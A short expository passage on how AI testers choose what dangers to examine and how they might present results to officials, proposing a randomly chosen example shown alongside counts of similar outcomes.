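Selection can affect this evidence too. Testers decide which dangers to look for, may need a company's permission to examine an unreleased model, and may have good reasons to keep the most worrying results secret. Their figures can also go out of date within months, and an official may forget a table of percentages much sooner than a demonstration in which a laptop answered their own question. Testers could offer both a demonstration and figures by showing an example picked at random from all the attempts they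 scored and telling the official how many of the others had the same result.
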